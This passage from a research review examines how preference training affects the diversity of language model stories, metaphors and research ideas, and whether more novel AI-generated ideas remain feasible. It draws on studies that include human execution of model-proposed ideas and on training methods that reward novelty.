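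The base model is also far from human writing, but in the opposite direction. This matters for methods such as ReDiPO and BACo, which recover diversity from a base model. A model that moves partway back towards its base could end up near the human range or well beyond it, and a diversity score alone can't show which. Li and colleagues did not test whether readers notice the flattening. They also gave the base model only the story but instructed the later checkpoints to continue it, so part of the change between the base model and the first trained checkpoint may come from the prompt.

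### Plots compared with human stories

In Kafka's *Give It Up*, a lost man asks a policeman the way to the station. The policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the story without this ending and collected 100 continuations. In 50 of them, the policeman tells the man to take the second left, and 16 mention a bakery as a landmark.

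To measure such repetition, they divide a story into segments of 30 or 50 words. From each point j in the story, a model writes 20 new continuations, and GPT-4 checks how many contain a plot element like the one in a later segment i. If that share is p_ij, the segment's score is

SG_i = Σ λ^j × (−log p_ij) / Σ λ^j

where the sums run over all points j before the segment and λ is 0.9. Repeats count more when the model has seen less of the story. If a plot element appears in half of the continuations at every point, it scores 0.7, and if it appears in one of 20, it scores 3.0. Elements that never reappear seem to get 13.8, the value for a probability of one in a million.

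Segments of human stories scored over 6 points higher on average than segments of Llama 3's stories. Wording explains little of this gap, because paraphrasing ten human stories lowered their scores by only 4%. On 20 pairs of plot segments, GPT-4's decisions also correlated with people's at 0.85, compared with 0.50 for embedding similarity and 0.23 for a count of word sequences. But the comparison favours human writers because it measures every story against continuations by a model, so a human plot could score as rare even if many other people had thought of it.

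Xu and colleagues also tried to use the score to write a better story. GPT-4 wrote the story in segments, and at each step a program kept the highest-scoring of 100 candidates. When the score was calculated from 20 continuations at each point in the story, the result matched human stories. With 100 continuations, it scored 3.8, 6.4 points below the human story for the same prompt. Small samples make fairly rare ideas look unique, because a plot element that appears in 2% of continuations has a 67% chance of being absent from 20 of them but only a 13% chance of being absent from 100.

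Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, also compared human stories with one another. They took Reddit stories for 44 prompts, using only those posted within 15 minutes of each other so that the writers were unlikely to have influenced one another. Ten models wrote stories for the same prompts. For each comparison, a judge read one story and decided which of two others had the more similar narrative.

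Two people judged each of 100 such comparisons and agreed 86% of the time. When the first story came from a model and the choice was between a human story and one by a different model, they chose the model's story 91% of the time. For a larger comparison, a program summarised each story's themes, actions and outcomes and compared the embeddings of the summaries. For most models, the summary of a second story by the same model was closer than that of a story from another source 80% to 90% of the time. For human writers, the figure was 31%.

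Since 50% would be an even split, human stories tended to be closer to a model's story than to another human's. This can happen if models write a generic story that lies between the human ones. For example, if four human stories are at the corners of a square with sides of length 1 and a model's story is in the middle, the model's story is 0.71 from each human story, while the human stories are at least 1 from each other.

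Thennal D K and Hatzel report that raising the temperature and telling models what to avoid did little to increase the variety of plots. They tested ten general-purpose models, however, so their results don't show whether methods such as DDPO or DARLING would increase it.

Changing the prompt can increase embedding diversity without adding many ideas. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for metaphors about 12 topics, first with a plain request and then with five rewordings. One rewording, which told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, raised the number of directions over which the embeddings spread from 13.8 to 44.8. But the effective number of ideas, based on a language model's label for the main idea in each metaphor, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant.

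Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the metaphors that the labelling model could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. But the share of metaphors the model couldn't classify rose from 20% to around 40%, and some of those may contain new ideas. The rewordings therefore changed more than vocabulary, but the gain in ideas was much smaller than the gain in embedding diversity suggests.

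### Counting only the good stories

Preference training can appear to help diversity when a comparison takes quality into account. Suppose a base model and a preference-trained model each write ten stories.

| | Base model | Preference-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Different plots among all ten stories | 10 | 4 |
| Good stories | 2 | 9 |
| Different plots among the good stories | 2 | 4 |
| Different plots per good story | 1.0 | 0.44 |

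Across all the stories, preference training cut the number of different plots by more than half. But among the good stories, the trained model produced four plots and the base model only two. The trained model's good stories still repeat plots more often, and they cover more plots only because there are so many more of them.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, found this pattern in computer programs, where they could check quality and meaning by running the code. They counted a program as valid if it ran without errors, and two programs as different if they gave different outputs. Preference-trained models produced more programs that were both valid and different than base models or models with only supervised fine-tuning did. Among valid programs alone, however, the preference-trained models repeated themselves more than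 the models with only supervised fine-tuning.

For stories, they had GPT-4.1-mini rate quality and similarity from 0 to 1, and defined the distance between two stories as

quality of the first × quality of the second × (1 − similarity)

On 100 Reddit prompts, preference-trained models were more diverse than base models when the diversity formula included story quality, but less diverse when it didn't. Quality strongly affects the result because the formula multiplies by both stories' quality scores. For example, two base-model stories with quality 0.3 and similarity 0.1 would have a distance of 0.08. Two trained-model stories with quality 0.8 and similarity 0.6 would have a distance of 0.26, even though their plots are much more alike.

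Quality can't compensate in this way once it is already high. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the distance by 27%, and a 21% fall in dissimilarity would cancel that gain. The result is therefore a good reason to prefer a post-trained model to its base model, but a much weaker reason to accept further collapse in diversity in a model that already writes well.

The answer also depends on how many stories someone is willing to sort through. If each model in the example wrote 100 stories, the base model might produce 20 good ones, each with a different plot, while a trained model limited to four plots would still repeat the same four.

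### Do different models write the same things?

Switching models may not help someone who finds one repetitive, because the second may repeat the first. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. When they reduced the embeddings of the answers to two dimensions, the answers formed two main clusters, a large one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver. On 100 open-ended prompts, answers by different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case.

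Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed 2,150 of the study's answers, from 43 models, and found that the picture of two clusters is misleading. They used a language model to label what each answer compared time to. The river appeared in 90% of the answers and weaving in only 3%, and there was a long tail of other comparisons. The river also appeared in 81% of 750 answers from 15 newer models. Since models already produce alternatives to the river, a method can make them more common without teaching the models new ones.

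Much of the raw similarity between answers also comes from answering the same question. Jiang and colleagues compare their scores with those for answers to unrelated prompts, which are 0.1 to 0.2. But Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same prompt typically score about 0.7 even when their ideas differ, as with time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs score above 0.8. The models do still converge, since 61% of pairs for the same prompt scored above 0.8 in Jiang and colleagues' test with min-p sampling.

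Neither study has a human baseline for the metaphors. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a group of people might give the same answer. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect answers from people online, but didn't use the results because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Stories provide better evidence, because researchers can compare them with published fiction. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) generated 20,000 stories with small models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, using prompts such as "Write a story". Half of the stories contain a lighthouse, a quarter have a character called Elias, and 88% contain at least one word from a list of 11. Elias is about 900 times as common in these stories as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels. A story with an unusual premise, such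 as an octopus that audits lighthouses, can therefore still have a stock setting.

Different models' plots overlap too. When Xu and colleagues scored Llama 3's stories against GPT-4's continuations instead of Llama 3's own, the scores rose by only 0.6 to 1.6 points. GPT-4's continuations therefore predicted the stories almost as well as Llama 3's did.

Hamilton and Mimno looked for the source in OLMo 3's public training data. Only about 4% of the stories in its post-training data contain any of the 11 words. The share rises from 3% in the supervised fine-tuning data to 8% in the chosen responses for DPO and 11% in the reinforcement learning data. They suspect, but haven't tested, that models learn to avoid the copyrighted characters and adult content in many of the other stories, and so settle on the safe ones. If other developers use similar data, their models could amplify the same small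 group of stories.

Reward models may also contribute. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the averages with scores from reward models and from language models used as judges. The scores agreed less with the human averages when the answers were similar in quality or when raters disagreed. If a reward model scores the river answer above the thief answer although readers like them equally, all the developers who use it will tend to get models that favor the river.

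Some of the drop in agreement is unavoidable, though. Suppose individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 around an answer's true merit, so an average of 25 ratings has an error of about 0.2. If true merit has a standard deviation of 0.6 across all the answers, a perfect judge's scores would correlate with the averages at 0.95. Among answers whose true merit has a standard deviation of only 0.2, the correlation would be just 0.71. Disagreement between raters makes the averages noisier still. Lower agreement on these answers is therefore weaker evidence of a fault in reward models than it first appears.

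### Different from which stories?

Most diversity rewards compare a story only with others by the same model. Suppose one model always writes about a shipwreck, a second about an octopus and a third about a drowned town. Each then learns to write all three plots equally often.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Two stories by the same model share a plot | 100% | 33% |
| Two stories by different models share a plot | 0% | 33% |
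| Plots available from the three models together | 3 | 3 |

Each model has become more diverse and would earn a much higher group reward, but the models have also become more alike, and readers as a whole have no new plots. Real models already overlap, so they would converge less dramatically, but the reward doesn't penalize this convergence.

Schaeffer and colleagues' reworded prompts had a milder effect of this kind. They made each model's metaphors more diverse, and the combined pool too. The differences between the models' average answers increased by a smaller amount, and on one of the three measures they did not clearly increase.

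A novelty reward has the same limitation if its reference set contains only the model's old responses. A model that stops writing about shipwrecks and starts writing about Elias in his lighthouse would earn the full reward. Adding stories by other models and by people to the reference set would help, but maximizing distance from human stories would be a poor goal, since gibberish is far from all of them. A better goal would be good stories that vary as much as those by different people.

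### What would a convincing test include?

A stronger test would give the same prompts to a model with ordinary post-training, the same model after training for diversity, several other models and human writers. Readers would see sets of, say, ten stories of similar length, without knowing who or what wrote them. They would mark the stories good enough to keep, then group those separately by plot, opening and emotional arc. The number of groups in each case would show which of these features vary, which a single diversity rating can't do. Grouping one model's stories together with those of other models and people would show whether its new plots are new only to that model.

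In a human baseline, ten stories by ten people will usually vary more than ten by one person, since a single writer, like a model, tends to repeat themes. A group of writers is the right comparison for a model that serves millions of readers, but a single writer is a fairer one for judging how inventive the model is. Researchers would also have to check that people, not chatbots, wrote the stories. Stories from before chatbots avoid that problem but may be in the models' training data.

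Automatic measures could extend the test to more stories than people can read, as long as the training reward didn't include any of those measures. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend checking such measures against human judgements of similarity and using those judgements to set the thresholds. Researchers could then test a method trained on embedding distance by measuring how much its stories vary in plot and emotional arc.

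## Do more original ideas stay feasible?

The events in a story don't have to be possible, but a research plan, a product or a design has to work in the real world, so an original idea for one is of little use if nobody can carry it out. Feasibility covers both whether people could carry out the idea with the time, money and materials they have, and whether it would then work. Researchers often score the second part separately and call it effectiveness.

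Originality and feasibility are both hard to score in advance. A judge can read a whole story before scoring it, but judging a research proposal requires predicting the results of experiments that nobody has run. Preference training relies on such predictions, so it may favour ideas that only look feasible.

### What happened when researchers tried the ideas

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared ideas from 49 language processing researchers with ideas from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the ideas concerned new ways of prompting language models, which takes little money or equipment to research. For each of seven topics, the system wrote 4,000 short ideas, but only about 200 were not near-duplicates. A language model then rewrote every proposal in the same style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing where they came from.

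| Score out of 10 | Researchers' ideas | Model's ideas, chosen by a model | Model's ideas, chosen by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The model's lead in novelty was statistically significant, while the small differences in feasibility were not. The researchers probably did not submit their best work, though. Most came up with their idea during the study, and on average they ranked it in the top 43% of their past ideas.

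Novelty and feasibility scores were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.07. This may not hold in general, because the topic had already excluded most expensive or impractical projects. The reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with novelty (0.73) but only weakly with feasibility (0.10). A reward model trained on such overall scores would therefore score novel ideas highly, almost regardless of their feasibility.

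A year later, for *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the model's. Each researcher chose topics and received a random idea from one of them. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent 103 hours on average and submitted their code and a short paper. Then 58 reviewers judged the submissions without knowing whether a person or the model had produced the idea.

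| Score out of 10 | Human ideas: before | After | Model's ideas: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas ended up with higher scores, but the differences were not statistically significant when each idea was counted once. The study is therefore good evidence that reviewers had overrated the model's ideas, but weaker evidence that the human ideas were better.

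Regression to the mean is an unlikely explanation because the researchers assigned ideas at random. Picking the ideas with the highest early scores would have favored some that scored high by luck, and those scores would have fallen on a second review. The model's ideas in the follow-up also started with about the same average novelty score as in the first study.

Reviewers in the follow-up didn't score feasibility again, but the changes participants made to the ideas give some evidence about it. Six of the model's 24 ideas called for human evaluators, such as native speakers of several languages, and participants replaced them with automatic evaluation to save time and money. None of the human ideas needed that change. Removing these six ideas from the analysis didn't change the main result. Participants had to make only about three changes per idea, whether it came from the model or a person,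 and only one project ended because its idea was too vague to carry out. The model's ideas were mostly feasible, but they worked less well than reviewers had expected.

The reviewers' written comments help explain why. Before execution, they often assumed that a method would work and judged how exciting that would be. Afterwards, they saw weak results, missing comparisons with simpler methods and heavy computing requirements. Even novelty scores fell by a point for the model's ideas, although the core methods had not changed. A training reward based only on proposals would have rated the model's ideas more than a point above the human ones for effectiveness, a lead that the experiments did not support.

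### The range of ideas in 2026

Newer models write more specific proposals than the 2024 result might suggest, but they still tend to propose the same kind of project. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) took 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences and identified four to eight earlier papers that probably led to each one. They gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and asked for a new idea. A language model then labelled the motivation and method of every human and machine idea.

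Only 12.1% of the human ideas were meant to connect separate lines of work, compared with 47.1% to 64.2% of the models' ideas, depending on the model. Combining or unifying existing methods was the main approach in 5.1% of the human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of the models'. The human ideas were more often about explaining a result, measuring something or looking for a risk.

The models' ideas were not all shallow. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how precisely an idea identifies the problem to solve, Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas scored 2.60 and those in the human papers scored 2.56. Ideas from the much smaller Qwen3 8B scored 1.76, and the labelling model flagged about a fifth of Qwen's ideas as superficial combinations.

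The prompt may explain part of the difference, because it told the models to find research gaps across the papers they were given, which invites projects that connect those papers. The human ideas also came from finished papers, after researchers had tried them and reviewers had accepted them, while the models' ideas were first attempts. Chen and colleagues did not measure feasibility, so their results don't show whether a model that combined papers less would propose projects that work less often.

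### Training for novelty and feasibility together

Li, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *LDC*, trained models directly on both novelty and feasibility. They first fine-tuned a model to read a paper and propose a follow-up idea, using 1,000 examples from a machine learning conference. They then built three reward models, for novelty, feasibility and effectiveness. Conference reviewers provided some of the novelty labels. Llama 3 inferred all the other labels from the papers and their reviews, basing feasibility on factors such as dataset size and model complexity.

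Reinforcement learning then trained the idea writer together with three controls, one for each reward. A control changes the numbers M that a layer of the model passes on:

new M = M + ε × W × M

W is a matrix learned during training, and ε sets the strength of the control, which has no effect when ε is 0. A user can therefore ask for more novelty by raising ε, without retraining the model. Li and colleagues tested this by raising only the strength of the novelty control.

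| Strength of the novelty control | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 6.4 | 6.4 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| Feasibility | 6.1 | 5.8 | 5.3 | 4.9 |

Feasibility fell at every step, including the first, where novelty did not rise. The size of the fall is uncertain because the paper's main results list a feasibility score of only 5.3 for the model with the novelty control alone, apparently at strength 1. That is still below the same model's score of 5.7 without controls.

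Emphasising novelty alone made ideas seem less practical, but rewarding both novelty and feasibility avoided this. In the full method, a small network sets the strength of all three controls before each sentence, so the model can emphasise novelty when it describes the method and feasibility when it plans the experiments. Fifteen experts rated ideas based on 30 papers, with three experts per idea. Compared with the reinforcement-trained Llama 3 model without controls, the full method raised novelty from 5.2 to 5.7 and feasibility from 5.7 to 6.4. Effectiveness was about the same, at 5.5 without the controls and 5.4 with them.

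Nobody carried out these ideas, so the experts' scores have the same weakness as the early scores in the execution study. An idea can seem feasible because its description leaves out the difficult parts. One highly rated idea in the paper, a learning method in which agents use "minimal communication protocols and enhanced environmental feedback", scored 6.4 for feasibility, but the printed description contains little that a researcher could build.

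Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, made the reward more specific. They trained a model to write plans for reaching a researcher's goal. To create the training data, they used a language model to extract a goal from each of a set of published papers, along with a rubric of ten things a good plan should include. Qwen3 30B, the model being trained, wrote a plan from the goal alone, and a frozen copy of it graded the plan using both the goal and the rubric.

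The grader accepts a rubric item only if the relevant part of the plan also follows seven general guidelines, which include being specific, having no overlooked flaws and making efficient use of money and effort. The reward is

accepted items / all items − penalty

The penalty is 1 if the plan exceeds 750 words or lacks the required markers, and 0 otherwise. A plan that satisfies seven of ten items scores 0.7, or −0.3 if it is 800 words long. Without a length limit, the model could satisfy more items just by writing more.

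Twenty-five machine learning experts then compared plans from the original and trained models for 100 goals, with three experts per goal. The table shows how often they preferred the trained model's plan.

| Criterion | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Meets the requirements | 77.1% |
| Soundness of the experiments | 72.5% |
| Likely to give better results | 73.4% |
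| Clear how to carry out | 43.7% |
| Feasibility | 36.4% |

Feasibility here means having fewer unnecessary steps and less unnecessary complexity, so the result doesn't show that the trained model's plans were impossible. The experts expected the plans to give better results but take more work than necessary.

The reward may have caused this. Every rubric item is something to include. Only one of the seven guidelines discourages needless effort, and the grader applied it poorly. During training, the grader's scores for cost and effort improved, while those from Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger model, got worse. Goel and colleagues stopped using later versions of the model partly because the plans were filling up with unnecessary details.

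Neither the reward nor the experts' ratings included novelty, so this study can't show whether originality reduces feasibility. The rubric might also discourage originality. In the study's example, the goal is to improve the instructions language models receive for using software tools. Two rubric items require trial and error modelled on how people learn tools, and a rule for deciding from successive versions when to stop revising. Both come from the original paper's solution rather than the goal, so a plan that solved the problem another way could lose points for omitting them. The experts rated 84% of rubric items as at least necessary for a good plan, but a good plan might not need the other 16%.

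### When a program can check the answer

In mathematics, a program can check whether a final answer is correct, so developers can reward unusual solutions without rewarding wrong answers. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, do this by adding a novelty bonus to GRPO:

A_i = GRPO advantage_i + γ × correct_i × (1 − highest similarity)

Here correct_i is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The similarity is between the solution's embedding and those of the other solutions in its group, plus up to six recent correct ones for the same problem. The last factor is therefore a form of marginal diversity.

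Suppose all six solutions to an easy problem are correct. They earn the same reward, so ordinary GRPO gives each an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from them. With γ set to 1, a solution whose similarity to its nearest neighbour is 0.9 gets an advantage of 0.1, while one with a similarity of 0.6 gets 0.4. An incorrect solution would get no bonus, however unusual.

ExTra's second technique is for problems that the model never solves. It finds a partial solution that the model wrote with little uncertainty, then has the model continue from there. The table shows average results on six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3 1.7B.

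| | Correct in one attempt | Solved within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.1% | 66.4% |
| Novelty bonus only | 51.1% | 70.6% |
| Restarting from partial solutions only | 48.0% | 65.2% |
| Both | 52.0% | 73.2% |
| Both, with γ at 5 | 41.6% | 60.9% |

A moderate bonus improved both accuracy and the range of problems solved. But when the bonus was five times as large (last row), the model did worse than with ordinary GRPO, even though a perfect check ensured that only correct solutions could earn it.

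Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, measure novelty as surprise instead. They trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model only on logic puzzles and then tested it on mathematics. A frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning assigns a probability p to each token in a solution. The surprise score s is the average of the 100 largest values of −log p. Averaging over all the tokens would hide the few unusual decisions in solutions that can run to 25,000 tokens. The reward for a correct solution is then

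ordinary reward + 0.1 × z

where z is the number of standard deviations by which s is above or below the average for correct solutions to the same puzzle, limited to between −2 and 2. A correct but very ordinary solution can therefore lose up to 0.2.

On OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 difficult problems, the bonus raised the number of problems solved within 32 attempts from 29 to 36. Single-attempt accuracy hardly changed, from 2.8% to 3.2%. Both models solved 20 of the problems, only the model with the bonus solved another 16, and only the model without it solved another nine. Two equally good models would split those 25 problems at least this unevenly nearly a quarter of the time, so the result is promising but not strong evidence.

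The bonus also had mixed effects on the training puzzles. Compared with ordinary training, the version used for the mathematics results raised the share solved from 53.5% to 66.7% on one type of puzzle but lowered it from 79.5% to 46.0% on another. The bonus's fixed reference brings back part of the creative paradox, which ExTra reduces by comparing new solutions with recent ones.

### Keeping several successful routes

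An agent, such as a program that shops online, can also complete a task in many ways. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* presents a method, DDO, that tries to preserve several of them. DDO starts from a successful attempt, returns the environment to an intermediate point, and has a stronger model try different actions from there. The stronger model continues each attempt to the end, so the data record which actions led to success.

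If q_ref(j) is the reference model's probability for action j among the successful ones, DDO aims for

q(j) ∝ q_ref(j)^α

Suppose the reference model chooses one successful route 90% of the time and another route 10%. The target keeps that split when α is 1 and gives each route 50% when α is 0. The main setting, 0.5, gives 75% and 25%. Soft Preference Learning flattens probabilities in a similar way, but it does so over all responses, including bad ones, while DDO does so only among actions known to have led to success.

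To train towards this target, DDO changes the DPO loss. For successful actions u and v, it calculates

m = log(p(u)/p(v)) − log(p_ref(u)/p_ref(v))

This is how far the trained model has shifted the odds between u and v from the reference model's. The same formula with q and q_ref in place of p and p_ref gives the target shift, m*. With p* = σ(βm*), the loss is

L = −p* log σ(βm) − (1 − p*) log(1 − σ(βm))

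When a successful action is paired with a failed one, p* is 1 and the loss is the ordinary DPO loss. Training therefore makes failed actions less likely without favoring one successful action over the others.

The table gives average results on two simple game environments and an online shop. Route coverage is the number of different successful routes divided by the number of valid attempts. All methods started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same branching data.

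| | Success rate | Route coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 66% | 0.36 |
| DPO | 68% | 0.31 |
| DivPO, choosing by frequency | 67% | 0.32 |
| DivPO, choosing by probability | 69% | 0.33 |
| DDO | 76% | 0.40 |

DDO improved both scores, while the adapted versions of DivPO left coverage below the starting model's. The extra routes also helped DDO recover from disruptions. When the researchers replaced one action in an attempt that had succeeded, DDO still completed the task 75.2% of the time, compared with 69.7% for DPO. But making successful routes equally likely, by setting α to 0, lowered the success rate from 92% to 87% in one of the game environments.

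### Ideas that have no checker

These methods depend on knowing which attempts succeeded. At 103 hours per idea, testing one GRPO group of eight research ideas would take more than 800 hours of work, and training needs thousands of groups. DDO also requires returning to an earlier point and trying something else, which is easy in a game but impossible after a product launch or many laboratory experiments.

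Developers could replace the checker with a model that predicts feasibility, but its mistakes would matter most for unusual ideas. Suppose half of ordinary ideas and a tenth of unusual ones would work, and the model is right 80% of the time about both kinds. Then 80% of the ordinary ideas it approves would work, but only 31% of the unusual ones. If training then gave approved ideas a novelty bonus, most of the bonus would go to ideas that fail. Quality thresholds for stories have a similar weakness, but readers can at least see for themselves whether a story works.

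Real judges may be much less accurate than this. In the 2024 comparison, Si and colleagues tested whether language models could separate the quarter of ideas that reviewers rated highest from the quarter they rated lowest. The best model was right 53.3% of the time (guessing would give 50%). The reviewers agreed with one another only 56.1% of the time on the same kind of test. Newer models may do better, but agreement with reviewers would not be enough if the reviewers are wrong about which ideas will work. In their follow-up, Si and colleagues suggest training judges on the results of past experiments instead.

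It is still unknown whether diversity-aware preference training makes open-ended ideas less feasible. The experiments on DivPO, Diverse-NS, ReDiPO, Soft Preference Learning, DDPO and CrPO measured diversity and quality, but not whether people could carry out the resulting ideas or whether the ideas would work. CrPO is the closest in subject because many of its training pairs concern research ideas, but its human evaluation covered only sentence endings. DivPO's agent experiments tested success and found that the method did not reduce it, but the tasks had fixed goals. Li and colleagues scored the feasibility of open-ended ideas, but they rewarded the novelty of each idea and did not measure how much a model's ideas differed from one another.

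Prompting studies can also leave feasibility unmeasured. In *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026) asked three commercial models for sets of 150 stories, slogans or new uses for everyday objects. Telling the models to stand out from other likely responses raised both diversity and automatic quality scores. One of the objects was a car tyre, but the study did not measure whether the suggested uses were practical.
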